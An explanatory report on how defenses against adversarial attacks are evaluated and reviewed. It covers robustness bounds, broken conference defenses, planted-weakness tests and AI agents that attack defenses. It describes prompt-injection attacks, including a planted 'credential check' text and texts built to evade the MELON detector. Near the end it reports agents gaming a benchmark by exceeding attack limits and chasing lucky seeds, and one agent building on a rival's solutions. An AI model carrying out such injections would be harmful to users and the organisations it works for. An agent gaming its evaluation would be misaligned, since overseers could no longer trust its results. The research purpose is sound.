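# Proposals to change how defenses against attacks on AI systems are reviewed and published

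## Why did researchers propose changing how defenses are published?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defenses, which are methods for keeping a model working correctly under attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 preprints on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Leading conferences have repeatedly accepted papers on defenses after peer review, and other researchers have defeated those defenses soon afterwards, often with simple attacks. Since 2018, researchers have therefore suggested changes to how authors state their claims, how conferences check them and how the field corrects them later.

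### Attacks, defenses and threat models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how small a change to a picture can alter the label that an image classifier gives it. For every pixel value in a picture, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a classifier of that period. They then moved every value a tiny step in that direction. The step matched the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, which is too small for a person to see. In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the model labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon.

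An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. An attack is a procedure for producing one. Stronger attacks than the one above use projected gradient descent, which repeats the small step many times and brings the picture back within the permitted amount of change after each step.

Defenses take many forms. PixelDefend, which appeared at a conference in 2018, tried to clean each picture before passing it to the classifier, by shifting it towards a nearby picture to which a second model assigned a higher probability. To judge whether such a method works, a reader has to know what it is supposed to withstand, since nobody can protect a classifier against an attacker who may repaint the whole picture or rewrite the model. Authors therefore state a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues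 (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into three parts:

- the attacker's goals (any wrong label, for instance, or one particular wrong label)
- the attacker's capabilities (for instance, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 steps)
- the attacker's knowledge of the model and the defense.

An attack breaks a defense if it shows that the defense's robustness claim is false within its own threat model. If the claim covers only small pixel changes, fooling the model with a rotated picture may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defense.

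Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the model and the defense completely, in what is called a white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from the long-standing principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A designer may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

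Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids, for example by presenting the request as research for a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, a third party makes the model act against its user's wishes by planting text in material the model reads, such as an email or a shared file.

Prompt Sandwiching defends against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the request comes last in the model's input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested it on tasks for assistants that can use software tools. The test set's ready-made attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of attempts. The researchers then used a language model to reword the planted text repeatedly, building on the versions that scored best, and the success rate rose above 95%. One of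 the successful texts said that company policy required a credential check before the assistant could carry out the user's request. The "check" was to invite an outsider into the company's chat workspace. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the planted text never told the assistant to drop it.

The ready-made texts were static attacks, which stay the same whatever defense is being tested. The search was an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs against a particular defense. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many defenses, explained the difference with a toy cipher in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Suppose a cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker reads the messages by moving the letters 13 places back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails every time, but the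 cipher is no safer, because the attacker can simply move the letters back 14 places instead.

"White-box" describes what an attacker knows and "adaptive" describes what an attacker does, though people often mention the two together. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defense called MELON, which runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Their search succeeded in 76% of attempts without any information about this design. With full information, the search soon found texts that instructed the model to ignore the planted instructions whenever it was only summarizing a file, and the success rate rose to 95%.

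### Why a defense is harder to check than accuracy

Measuring a classifier's ordinary accuracy is simple. A researcher runs the model on pictures that were not in its training data and reports the share it labels correctly. Chance may make this figure slightly too high or too low, but it is not biased in either direction, and using more pictures makes it more precise.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Under the strict definition in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), an input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change that the threat model allows. There are too many changes to test them all. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, the picture has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions. Croce and colleagues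 note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general, even for very small networks under the usual limits on change. Random sampling does not help much either, because an attacker would search for rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

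So researchers run attacks and count the inputs that survive. Any single attack tries only some of the permitted changes. An input that is safe under all of them will certainly survive the attack, but other inputs will survive too, because the attack missed the change that would have fooled the model. Hence, on any given set of test inputs:

*true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy measured under any one permitted attack*

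A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. In an invented example, a team tests its defense on 100 pictures, its attack leaves 62 with the right label, and it reports 62%. A second researcher runs another attack within the same threat model that leaves only 9 with the right label. The true robust accuracy on those pictures is then at most 9%. The 62% is correct as a result for the first attack, but it overstates the defense's robustness. If the first attack had also caused errors on 2 of the 9 pictures that survived the second, only 7 would have survived both, and the bound would fall to 7%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to take the worst result for each input across all their attacks before averaging.

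Chatbot defenses are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. This measure reverses the inequality, because the success rate of any one attack is at most that of the best permitted attack. The 1% rate for Prompt Sandwiching was therefore a lower bound, and the true rate was much higher.

The error also always favors the defense. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that average error on an ordinary test set is an unbiased estimate, whereas error measured under a chosen attack always understates the worst case. A bad setting or a programming mistake in the attack makes the defense look better. Authors who see their attack fail have every reason to be pleased, and they can tell little from the result about whether the defense was strong or the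 attack was weak.

PixelDefend, a defense that cleans each image before classifying it, is one example. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy on a standard set of small images when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 steps. It dismissed attacking the cleaning step and the classifier together, because computing gradients through the cleaning step took a lot of computation and was numerically unstable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the cleaning step as normal but used a simpler approximation of it to compute the gradients. Accuracy fell to 9%. Most of the adversarial examples still existed, but the defense had kept the usual attacks from getting a usable gradient, an effect that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

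An upper bound can also be close to a model's true robustness. The same researchers attacked a model that its developers had trained on adversarial examples, generating new ones throughout training, and could not reduce its robustness below the figure its developers had claimed. But a reader who has only the two original papers cannot be sure which figure will survive later attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists.

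In principle, a proof could settle whether a defense works. Certified methods calculate a guaranteed lower bound on a model's robust accuracy on the inputs tested. Croce and colleagues warn that these bounds are often far below the real value, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. NIST describes most available protections as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

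### Carlini's diagnosis

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for testing defenses, and by 2020 most researchers who proposed a new defense tried at least one adaptive attack on it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all thirteen published defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In an accompanying essay, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini named three causes.

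One reason he gave is that evaluation is hard, and people who come from machine learning do not easily learn to think like computer security researchers. This is the best supported of his points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also found that researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could still test their defenses poorly. Tramèr and colleagues saw researchers reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to the new one. They partly blamed attack papers, which are their own specialty, because these usually show the attack that worked and leave out how the researchers found it.

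Carlini also saw a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had recently received between fifty and a hundred defense papers. With that many submissions, a few will go to reviewers who have never broken a defense, and some of those will be accepted by luck. As a hypothetical example, if a conference received 75 papers and each had a 95% chance of getting an expert reviewer, about four would not get one. Carlini didn't say how many experts were available, so the size of the shortage is unknown.

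The last cause Carlini gives is that researchers gain nothing by breaking their own defenses. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini argued that strong attacks also take time and that nobody requires them, but he did not accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

He presented all this as his own view of the field, based on experience, and said he had no solution. He also complained that reviewers rejected modest defenses with narrow threat models and favored papers that claimed high accuracy against every attack, which he thought were the most likely to be wrong.

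### The proposals, by stage

Some of the proposals apply before an author submits a paper. Athalye and colleagues asked for testable claims, meaning robustness claims specific enough for a stated experiment to disprove. Their example specifies 90% accuracy, a maximum change of 0.031 to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), and what the attacker knows (full white-box access). Anyone who stays within that limit and pushes accuracy below 90% has refuted the claim. A dated prediction adds a deadline and a probability. For example, authors might give their claim an 80% chance of still standing in two years. Both practices make it harder for authors to explain away a successful attack, though neither makes anyone better at attacking.

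Two other proposals would change the review itself. Attack-expert review would send each defense paper to someone experienced in breaking defenses, who might only read it or might also attack the code. This would address the problem of unqualified reviewers, but Carlini found that such experts are scarce. Automatic tests would spare them some of the work. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning, and proposed it as a minimum test for any new defense. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so the two groups disagree about how much can be learned from such a package.

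The remaining proposals would reward people for finding mistakes after publication. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that conferences reserve a place for peer-reviewed papers that challenge earlier ones. Their proposal covers all of machine learning, and a broken defense is one kind of error the track could correct. Prizes and open contests would pay outsiders to break defenses, whether or not the work led to a publishable paper.

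## What would review by an attack expert involve?

Stricter review of a defense paper could mean a few minutes of arithmetic or several days of hostile testing. It helps to separate three levels of effort:

- In a figure check, any careful reviewer looks for reported results that cannot be true.
- In expert review, the conference assigns every defense paper to at least one person with experience in breaking defenses.
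- In a trial attack, someone independent of the authors attacks the submitted code before the conference accepts the paper.

Carlini has asked for the figure check most plainly. The checklist he and his colleagues published in 2019 is written for reviewers as well as authors. He returned to the subject five years later because the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference, had accepted defenses with impossible results two years running. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) shows readers how to find such results themselves.

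Carlini argues for expert review in the same essay. He says he knows nothing about complexity theory, but he would know to call in an expert if a conference sent him a paper that claimed to settle the field's most famous open problem. He thinks reviewers should be equally suspicious of a new defense. He does not draft a rule for assigning experts, and when he urged IEEE S&P in 2023 to develop "better processes", he did not specify them. Nobody seems to have proposed making the trial attack a formal condition of acceptance. Carlini attacks defenses on his own initiative, usually after a conference has accepted the paper.

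### Checking for impossible numbers

The simplest figure check uses MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the model chooses among ten labels. Defense papers usually let the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3, which leaves the digit readable. This limit is called the budget, and many papers also plot accuracy for larger budgets.

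Now take a picture that is solid grey, with the value 0.5 at every pixel. No pixel of any original picture can be further than 0.5 from that value:

*|x − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1*

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every test picture into the same grey one. If the model labels the grey picture "3", it is right only for the pictures that originally showed a 3. If the ten digits are equally common, robust accuracy at this budget cannot exceed 10%. They are only roughly equally common in MNIST, so the exact limit there is slightly higher. The limit holds for every model and training method, and guessing at random doesn't raise it. If a paper reports 60% at this budget, its attack must have been poor or faulty.

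Other checks follow from similar reasoning. An attacker can leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy on the same pictures. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so increasing the budget should never make an attack succeed less often. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack with many small steps should do better than one with a single step, and that an attacker who can see inside the model should do better than one who can only query it. If a paper reports the opposite, its authors probably ran the stronger attack incorrectly.

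An impossible result at a budget of 0.5 shows that the evaluation is faulty, but someone still has to run a working attack to find out whether the claim at 0.3 is false. Many false claims are also plausible, so checking the figures won't catch them. PixelDefend's claim, for example, broke no mathematical limit, and disproving it took a new attack. Checking the figures is even less useful for papers on language models, because a model can always achieve an attack success rate near zero by refusing every request. Most of the twelve recent defenses that Nasr and colleagues bypassed had rates near zero in their original papers.

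### Sabre and AI-Guardian

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters noise from an input and reconstructs it before the model classifies it. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting. According to Carlini's essay, one of the paper's graphs showed an accuracy of more than 60%, about six times the ceiling, on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. Elsewhere the paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack.

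Diallo and Patras attributed the second oddity to their filter also removing ordinary noise, which made the inputs easier to classify. Carlini replied that, in that case, an attacker who changed nothing would do more damage than the attacks in the paper, so those attacks must have been very weak.

Carlini then looked at the evaluation code, which approximated the gradient of the cleaning step, the technique that had defeated PixelDefend. This technique is useful when the true gradient is unusable, but here it hindered the attack. Carlini reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that Sabre's accuracy fell to 0% after he corrected one line.

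Diallo and Patras answered that the code they had first released was incomplete, and they released a new version with a component that their paper had not described. The new code also rounded the input values at one point. The attack did need an approximation for that step, but the code left it out. Carlini added it by changing one more line, and he reports that accuracy then fell below the baseline. Diallo and Patras maintained that the missing details were not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper had no room for them. Carlini disagreed, arguing that if the defense needed the component to be secure, the paper should have described it, and if it did not, his first attack still stood.

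The authors next said the defense needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, a set of small color images. Over six weeks, Carlini sent them six emails asking for the code or at least a description. He also asked the conference's program chairs for help, but after several exchanges he still had nothing he could test. He published his attack on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the authors sent him a revision that changed about 300 lines. Carlini disabled one line while running the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again.

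This account, including the authors' side of the correspondence, comes from Carlini. His attacks are easier to verify than the correspondence because he printed the first two in full, and each changes a single line.

Checking the figures would have caught the problem with Sabre's graph before acceptance. A trial attack would probably have found the faulty line of code too, if the reviewers had had the code and it had not changed while they worked. After the first attack, Carlini had difficulty because the defense kept changing.

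The previous year's paper, which proposed a defense called AI-Guardian, had similar faults. AI-Guardian places a secret pattern over part of each picture, then uses a secret key to translate the model's answer back. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered these secrets by querying the system. For example, he found the area the pattern covered by changing one pixel at a time and noting which changes did not affect the output. This takes 785 queries on MNIST, whose pictures measure 28 by 28 pixels. The attack cut AI-Guardian's robust accuracy from a claimed 98% to 8%, and the defense's authors acknowledged that it worked.

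A careful reader could have suspected as much from the paper's graphs. They showed attacks succeeding at most 30% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 2.0, although a change of 1.0 is enough to turn any picture into any other. (Carlini's later essay gives the limit as 2.5.) On MNIST, one attack's success rate fell from 20% to less than 10% when the limit rose from 0.75 to 1.0. The paper also claimed that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time, though nearly all of the digit lies in that area.

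These two cases show that IEEE S&P accepted papers that a figure check would have stopped. They are weak evidence of how common such papers are, because Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". A defense with more plausible graphs would not have attracted his attention in the same way.

### How many hours would it take?

In early 2020, Carlini counted 50 to 100 defense submissions at each large machine-learning conference. By 2023, he wrote of hundreds of published defenses a year. There does not seem to be a newer count for a single conference, but conferences have grown quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions of all kinds in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade.

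The estimate below uses two cases: 75 defense papers, the middle of Carlini's range, and 300, which assumes that their number has quadrupled. The hours per paper are also assumptions. Carlini says that breaking a published defense typically takes just a few hours, but the table uses 20 because few reviewers have his practice and because a sound defense takes longer to test than a weak one. A reviewer can stop after finding a successful attack, but must otherwise keep looking for some time before the failure to find one is evidence that the defense is sound.

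| Level of review | Hours per paper | Total for 75 papers | Total for 300 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure check | 0.5 | 37.5 | 150 |
| Expert review | 5 | 375 | 1,500 |
| Trial attack | 20 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

If each expert spends 20 hours per conference, expert review would require 19 people in the smaller case and 75 in the larger one, while trial attacks would require 75 and 300. In a 2024 essay, Carlini put the number of people capable of breaking such defenses in the hundreds, if not thousands. Expert review therefore looks feasible. A trial attack on each of 300 submissions would take up much of the available expertise for one conference, and machine learning alone has three large conferences.

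The total time depends heavily on whether reviewers get working code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses from ICLR 2018 as attacking them, according to a footnote in the 2019 checklist. At that ratio, a 20-hour attack would require another 100 hours of rebuilding, so reviewing 75 papers at 120 hours each would take 9,000 hours.

A conference could save most of the work by attacking only the defenses in papers that its reviewers already want to accept. If these made up a quarter of 75 submissions, 19 trial attacks would take 380 hours, about as much as expert review of all 75. Security conferences publish fewer defenses, so they would have less to do. Carlini limited his later offer of a free dinner for quick breaks to security conferences for this reason.

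Less experienced people could also do part of the work. In an earlier project, Carlini advised four undergraduates who had never attacked a model before. Together they broke several published defenses, and Carlini wrote none of the experimental code. An expert could therefore supervise several beginners during a review, although students working on a research project have more time than reviewers do. Automatic attacks might also save time.

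Carlini seems to have changed his mind about the shortage of reviewers since 2020. By 2024 he thought plenty of people had the skill and was surprised that so few of them used it. If he is right, conferences mainly need to find these people and persuade them to review.

### Deadlines, anonymity and rivalry

The review schedule is long enough for a 20-hour attack. According to the *Call for Papers* for the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), another leading security conference, authors in the second of two rounds submitted papers by 29 April and received decisions eleven weeks later, on 17 July. The committee announced early rejections on 12 June, so reviewers could have left the heavier testing for the remaining five weeks.

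Authors have much less time to answer. CCS gave them from 29 June to 1 July to reply to their reviewers. A reviewer's attack can contain mistakes too, such as changing an input by more than the permitted amount, and three days is not long to find one in unfamiliar code. Authors whose paper is wrongly rejected in the first round also cannot resubmit it to the second under CCS rules. A fair procedure would at least require the reviewer to give the authors the attack code and the altered inputs, preferably well before the reply period.

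Anonymity makes such an exchange awkward but not impossible. Carlini normally writes to a defense's authors, asks questions and gets their code. In double-blind review, where neither side knows the other's name, the questions would have to go through the chairs or wait for the reply period. CCS recommends hosting the code on services that conceal the authors' identity and do not let authors track who visits. Its rules are less helpful for large files. For example, authors may supply a reduced sample of a dataset over one gigabyte, but the 2019 checklist calls for the exact model they evaluated. The chairs offer to arrange storage for material that authors cannot reduce.

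Reviewers' own interests could bias them in either direction. A reviewer with a competing defense benefits if the paper is rejected, while one who specializes in attack papers may benefit if it is accepted, because breaking a published defense can lead to a paper and breaking a submission leads only to a rejection. CCS forbids reviewers to use submitted code for anything except judging the paper, so an expert who found an attack during review could not simply publish it. The work would also be unpaid, and few people would know who had done it.

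CCS's conflict-of-interest rules do not solve this. They exclude an author's recent co-authors, close relatives, current or former doctoral advisers and students, and colleagues at the same institution. They do not list competitors, though authors may declare other conflicts and explain them to the chairs.

The danger is greatest when an expert reviews a defense without attacking it, because the committee may have to trust one person's opinion that the defense looks weak. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic in a figure check. If a trial attack succeeds, a third person can confirm the result by measuring how far the altered pictures differ from the originals and running the model on them. A failed attack is harder to judge, because a reviewer who wanted the paper accepted might not have tried hard.

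### Is it practical to reform review?

Schaeffer and colleagues prefer their refutation track to any reform of review, which they consider impractical for several reasons. Reviewers are either unpaid volunteers or authors who must review in exchange for having their own papers considered. Good reviewers can win free registration, and conferences can, but seldom do, reject the papers of authors who review badly. Reviewers have only several weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. Submissions have grown faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. Schaeffer and colleagues also know of no more reliable way to judge so many papers in so short a time.

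Much of this is a sound objection to trial attacks on every submission. Twenty hours is a lot to ask of an unpaid reviewer, and the most capable reviewers would have the strongest reason to save their attacks for publication. The argument about time is weaker for defenses than for machine-learning papers in general. Schaeffer and colleagues draw on experience with many kinds of research, including theoretical work and studies of the brain. A flawed defense can often be broken with a known attack, which is why Carlini can describe the work as taking hours.

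A figure check avoids nearly all of these objections because it takes minutes and requires no experience of attacks. A conference could introduce it by asking reviewers, on the review form, whether accuracy ever rises under attack or exceeds the ceiling at a large budget. Carlini concluded that the reviewers of the two IEEE S&P papers were either unable to do the work properly or too overworked to do it. A question on the form would help in either case.

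Its benefits would be modest, however, and authors could easily evade it. If they knew that reviewers looked at the result for a budget of 0.5, they could end the graph at 0.4. To prevent this, conferences would have to require authors to extend the graph until attacks succeed every time, as the 2019 checklist recommends. Carlini and colleagues also warn against using their list as a mechanical test. A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defenses do not. A conference should therefore treat most items as prompts for questions and reject papers only for impossible results.

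Review by an attack expert would take a manageable number of hours, but the case for it is based on Carlini's experience and on examples of bad papers that passed review. It doesn't include a comparison of what expert and ordinary reviewers catch.

### What conferences ask for now

Two leading security conferences include parts of these proposals in their published rules. For 2026, ACM CCS has a separate track for the security and privacy of machine learning, with its own committee. This makes it more likely that a paper will get a suitable reviewer, but doesn't guarantee one with attack experience. Papers in the track must state a threat model that describes the attacker and how practical the attack would be, and their evaluation must fit that threat model.

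CCS also requires authors to supply the code and data behind their main results within three days of submission, or to justify why they cannot. Reviewers may use this material, and authors may not change it after the deadline. Under such a rule, a committee could have held Sabre to a single version. But the call does not require authors to test a defense with adaptive attacks, and it does not guarantee that an experienced attacker will review the defense. It also forbids reviewers to upload any part of a submission, including code, to public AI services, which limits the automated help they can use.

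The IEEE S&P 2027 call for papers likewise has no rule about adaptive attacks or attack experts. The conference strongly encourages authors to provide code with their submissions and forbids later updates. Its chairs may approve qualified outside reviewers, so they could bring in an attack expert without changing any rule. The committee already includes Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the 2019 checklist.

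IEEE S&P also publishes each accepted paper with a short statement of the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors may add a reply. A reviewer who doubted a defense but could not break it would be able to record the doubt in the statement, and readers would see it alongside the claim.

Calls for papers are mainly instructions to authors, and program chairs may give reviewers further guidance in private, so attack experts may already review many of the defenses submitted to some conferences. IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited papers on both new attacks and new defenses for its 2026 meeting, so its chairs should have less trouble finding reviewers who know how to attack AI systems.

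After acceptance, authors at both security conferences can have a separate committee examine their code. IEEE S&P checks whether the code is available, runs and reproduces the paper's results. This helps find missing files and misreported numbers, but it does not test robustness. If the authors' attack contains a bug, rerunning the code will normally reproduce the same inflated accuracy.

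## Can an automatic test or an AI agent do the attacker's job?

Experts who can judge whether a paper's attack was strong enough are hard to find, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Some test the paper's attack on a model with a known weakness. Others give the defense to an AI agent, a language model that can run code and use software tools, and let it look for an attack.

### Testing an attack on a planted weakness

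Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without having to prove the opposite, but critics of a defense usually have to produce a working attack before anyone accepts that the claim is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues would instead presume that a defense is not robust until its authors show that they tested it with an attack capable of breaking it.

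Their binarization test is a way to check this for image classifiers. In most classifiers, many layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer uses these to choose a label. The test keeps all the layers except the last. For each test picture, the tester takes four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the picture, all well within the permitted limit on changes, and one or more copies exactly at the limit.
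2. Run all the copies through the defended model and record their features.
3. Train a new final layer on these features. It must give the label 0 to the original and the slightly altered copies, and the label 1 to the copies at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the paper's own attack on the new two-label model, starting from the original picture.

If *f* stands for the layers that the tester kept and *g* for the new final layer, the new model is *h(x) = g(f(x))*. For an original picture *x* and a copy *x′* at the limit *ε*:

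*h(x) = 0, h(x′) = 1, and the distance between x and x′ is ε*

The copy *x′* is therefore an adversarial example within the threat model. Suppose the limit is 8 steps per pixel value. The slightly altered copies might differ from the original by at most 4 steps, and the planted copy by 8. If an attack may use all 8 steps and still finds no picture with the label 1, it has missed one that is known to exist, so there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong with the original defense.

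The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random changes to the pictures, about as many as the number of queries the attack makes. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to show anything. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random changes.

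Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. For these, the tester plants examples that the detector accepts. A second version of the test instead requires the attack to find examples that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

### What the test caught and missed

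Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen published, peer-reviewed defenses. They broke two of the defenses, and other researchers had already broken the rest. The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen, including the two that Zimmermann and colleagues broke, failed the test.

One of the newly broken defenses had a test score of only 4%. In the original evaluation, part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack, so the model changed while it was being measured. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, which raised the score to 100%. The same improved attack cut the defense's robust accuracy from about 60% to 1% or less. The original attack on the other defense had ignored its detector. A new attack on both the model and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

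The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack was aimed away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. This mistake had no effect in the test because the two-label model is always right about the original picture. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

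An evaluation must therefore pass the test to be trustworthy, but passing is not enough, because an attack may find the planted example and still miss a different weakness in the original model. A failed test also does not prove that the defense is weak. Four of the stronger attacks that researchers later used to break these defenses failed the test too, although they scored better than the original attacks.

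All thirteen defenses turned out to be weak, so they can't show how often the test would reject a careful evaluation of a sound defense. According to the web page for *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, the test could have prevented eleven flawed publications. That is plausible only if the defenses' authors would have run it honestly and acted on the result, or if reviewers would have insisted on it. Authors choose the difficulty of the test, so a reviewer would need to see the random-change score as well as the attack's score.

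Maura Pintor and colleagues had earlier proposed indicators of attack failure, which are measurements taken while an attack is running. They can reveal, for example, that the gradients have shrunk to almost nothing. A researcher can use them to learn what went wrong, whereas a low binarization score shows only that something did. But Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the indicators are designed for attacks that use gradients, while their own test works with any kind of attack. Researchers could easily use the two methods together.

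The binarization test needs some adjustment for classifiers with an unusual final stage, and it may be impossible for a few designs. It is also hard to transfer to chatbots, because a threat model for text rarely has a precise limit on how far an attacker may change the input. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose unusual defenses design their own tests on the same principle.

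### Agents that attack the code

An agent could replace the authors' attack altogether. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. They began with more than 600,000 preprints from the previous ten years and narrowed them down to 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defenses and came with code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 46 papers with 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified defenses from an online course that teaches people how to attack such systems.

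The agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the model, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it can change them. It has to return altered versions within that limit. A separate program can then check the altered pictures and measure the model's accuracy on them, so nobody has to trust the agent's own account. The attack counts as a success if accuracy falls below half of what it was on the unaltered pictures.

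The researchers divided the work into four stages, much as a human attacker would. The agent first gets the model to run on a picture, then makes the whole defense differentiable so that it can compute gradients. Next it tries a single-step attack to see whether the gradients are useful, and finally it runs a many-step attack. In the March 2025 preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

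Most of the losses therefore came before the final attack. Nasr and colleagues observe that simple algorithms break image defenses far better than people can, whereas most attacks on ordinary computer systems depend on human ingenuity. Much of the human skill in attacking image defenses goes into making those algorithms usable, and the agents struggled with this too. When a defense gave misleading gradients, the agents never found the right fix. They also failed on all 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

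In the final version, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report better results on real defenses:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A conference that chose its tool by exercise results could easily choose the weaker one.

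The 37% doesn't measure the share of false claims that the agents found. Some of the 51 defenses may be sound, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The benchmark also requires more than refuting a defense's claim. If a model has 90% ordinary accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, an agent that pushed accuracy down to 50% would refute the claim, but the benchmark would count this as a failure. A success doesn't prove that the original defense is broken either, since the researchers warn that they sometimes simplified a defense or chose poor settings for it.

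### Results with newer models

These figures come from models more than a year old, and no AutoAdvExBench results seem to have been published for the models of 2026. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public record of attacks, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other experiments show that newer agents can do much more, though on different tasks.

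*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 existing attack methods for language models and told them to invent better ones. Each agent repeatedly wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computing power and looked at the score. The researchers then tested the methods on examples the agents had not seen. Against an OpenAI model that filters harmful requests, the best method by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-written methods succeeded every time, while the best existing method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning.

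The agents mostly combined and tuned known ideas, and did much worse without the library. They also had a clear score to improve and full access to the models' internal values, which made their task easier in some ways than reading an unfamiliar defense and finding its weaknesses. *Claudini* therefore shows that agents can make a known kind of attack much stronger, but it leaves open how many of the 51 real defenses they could break today.

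Some agents cheated, too. After running out of real improvements, Claude began exceeding the permitted attack length and searching for lucky random starting points. This improved its score during development but did not help on the unseen examples. Another agent, running on GPT-5.5, tried to build on a competing agent's solutions, and the researchers had to stop the run and go back to an earlier point. Anyone who uses such an agent has to check its results separately, on data the agent has not seen.

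For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to adapt the planted text to each defense. The program starts with known attack texts and, like the search that defeated Prompt Sandwiching, keeps building on those that succeed most often. In each of a few rounds, the language model first guesses what kind of defense is in use. The program receives only the success rate of each text, not the defense's code or identity.

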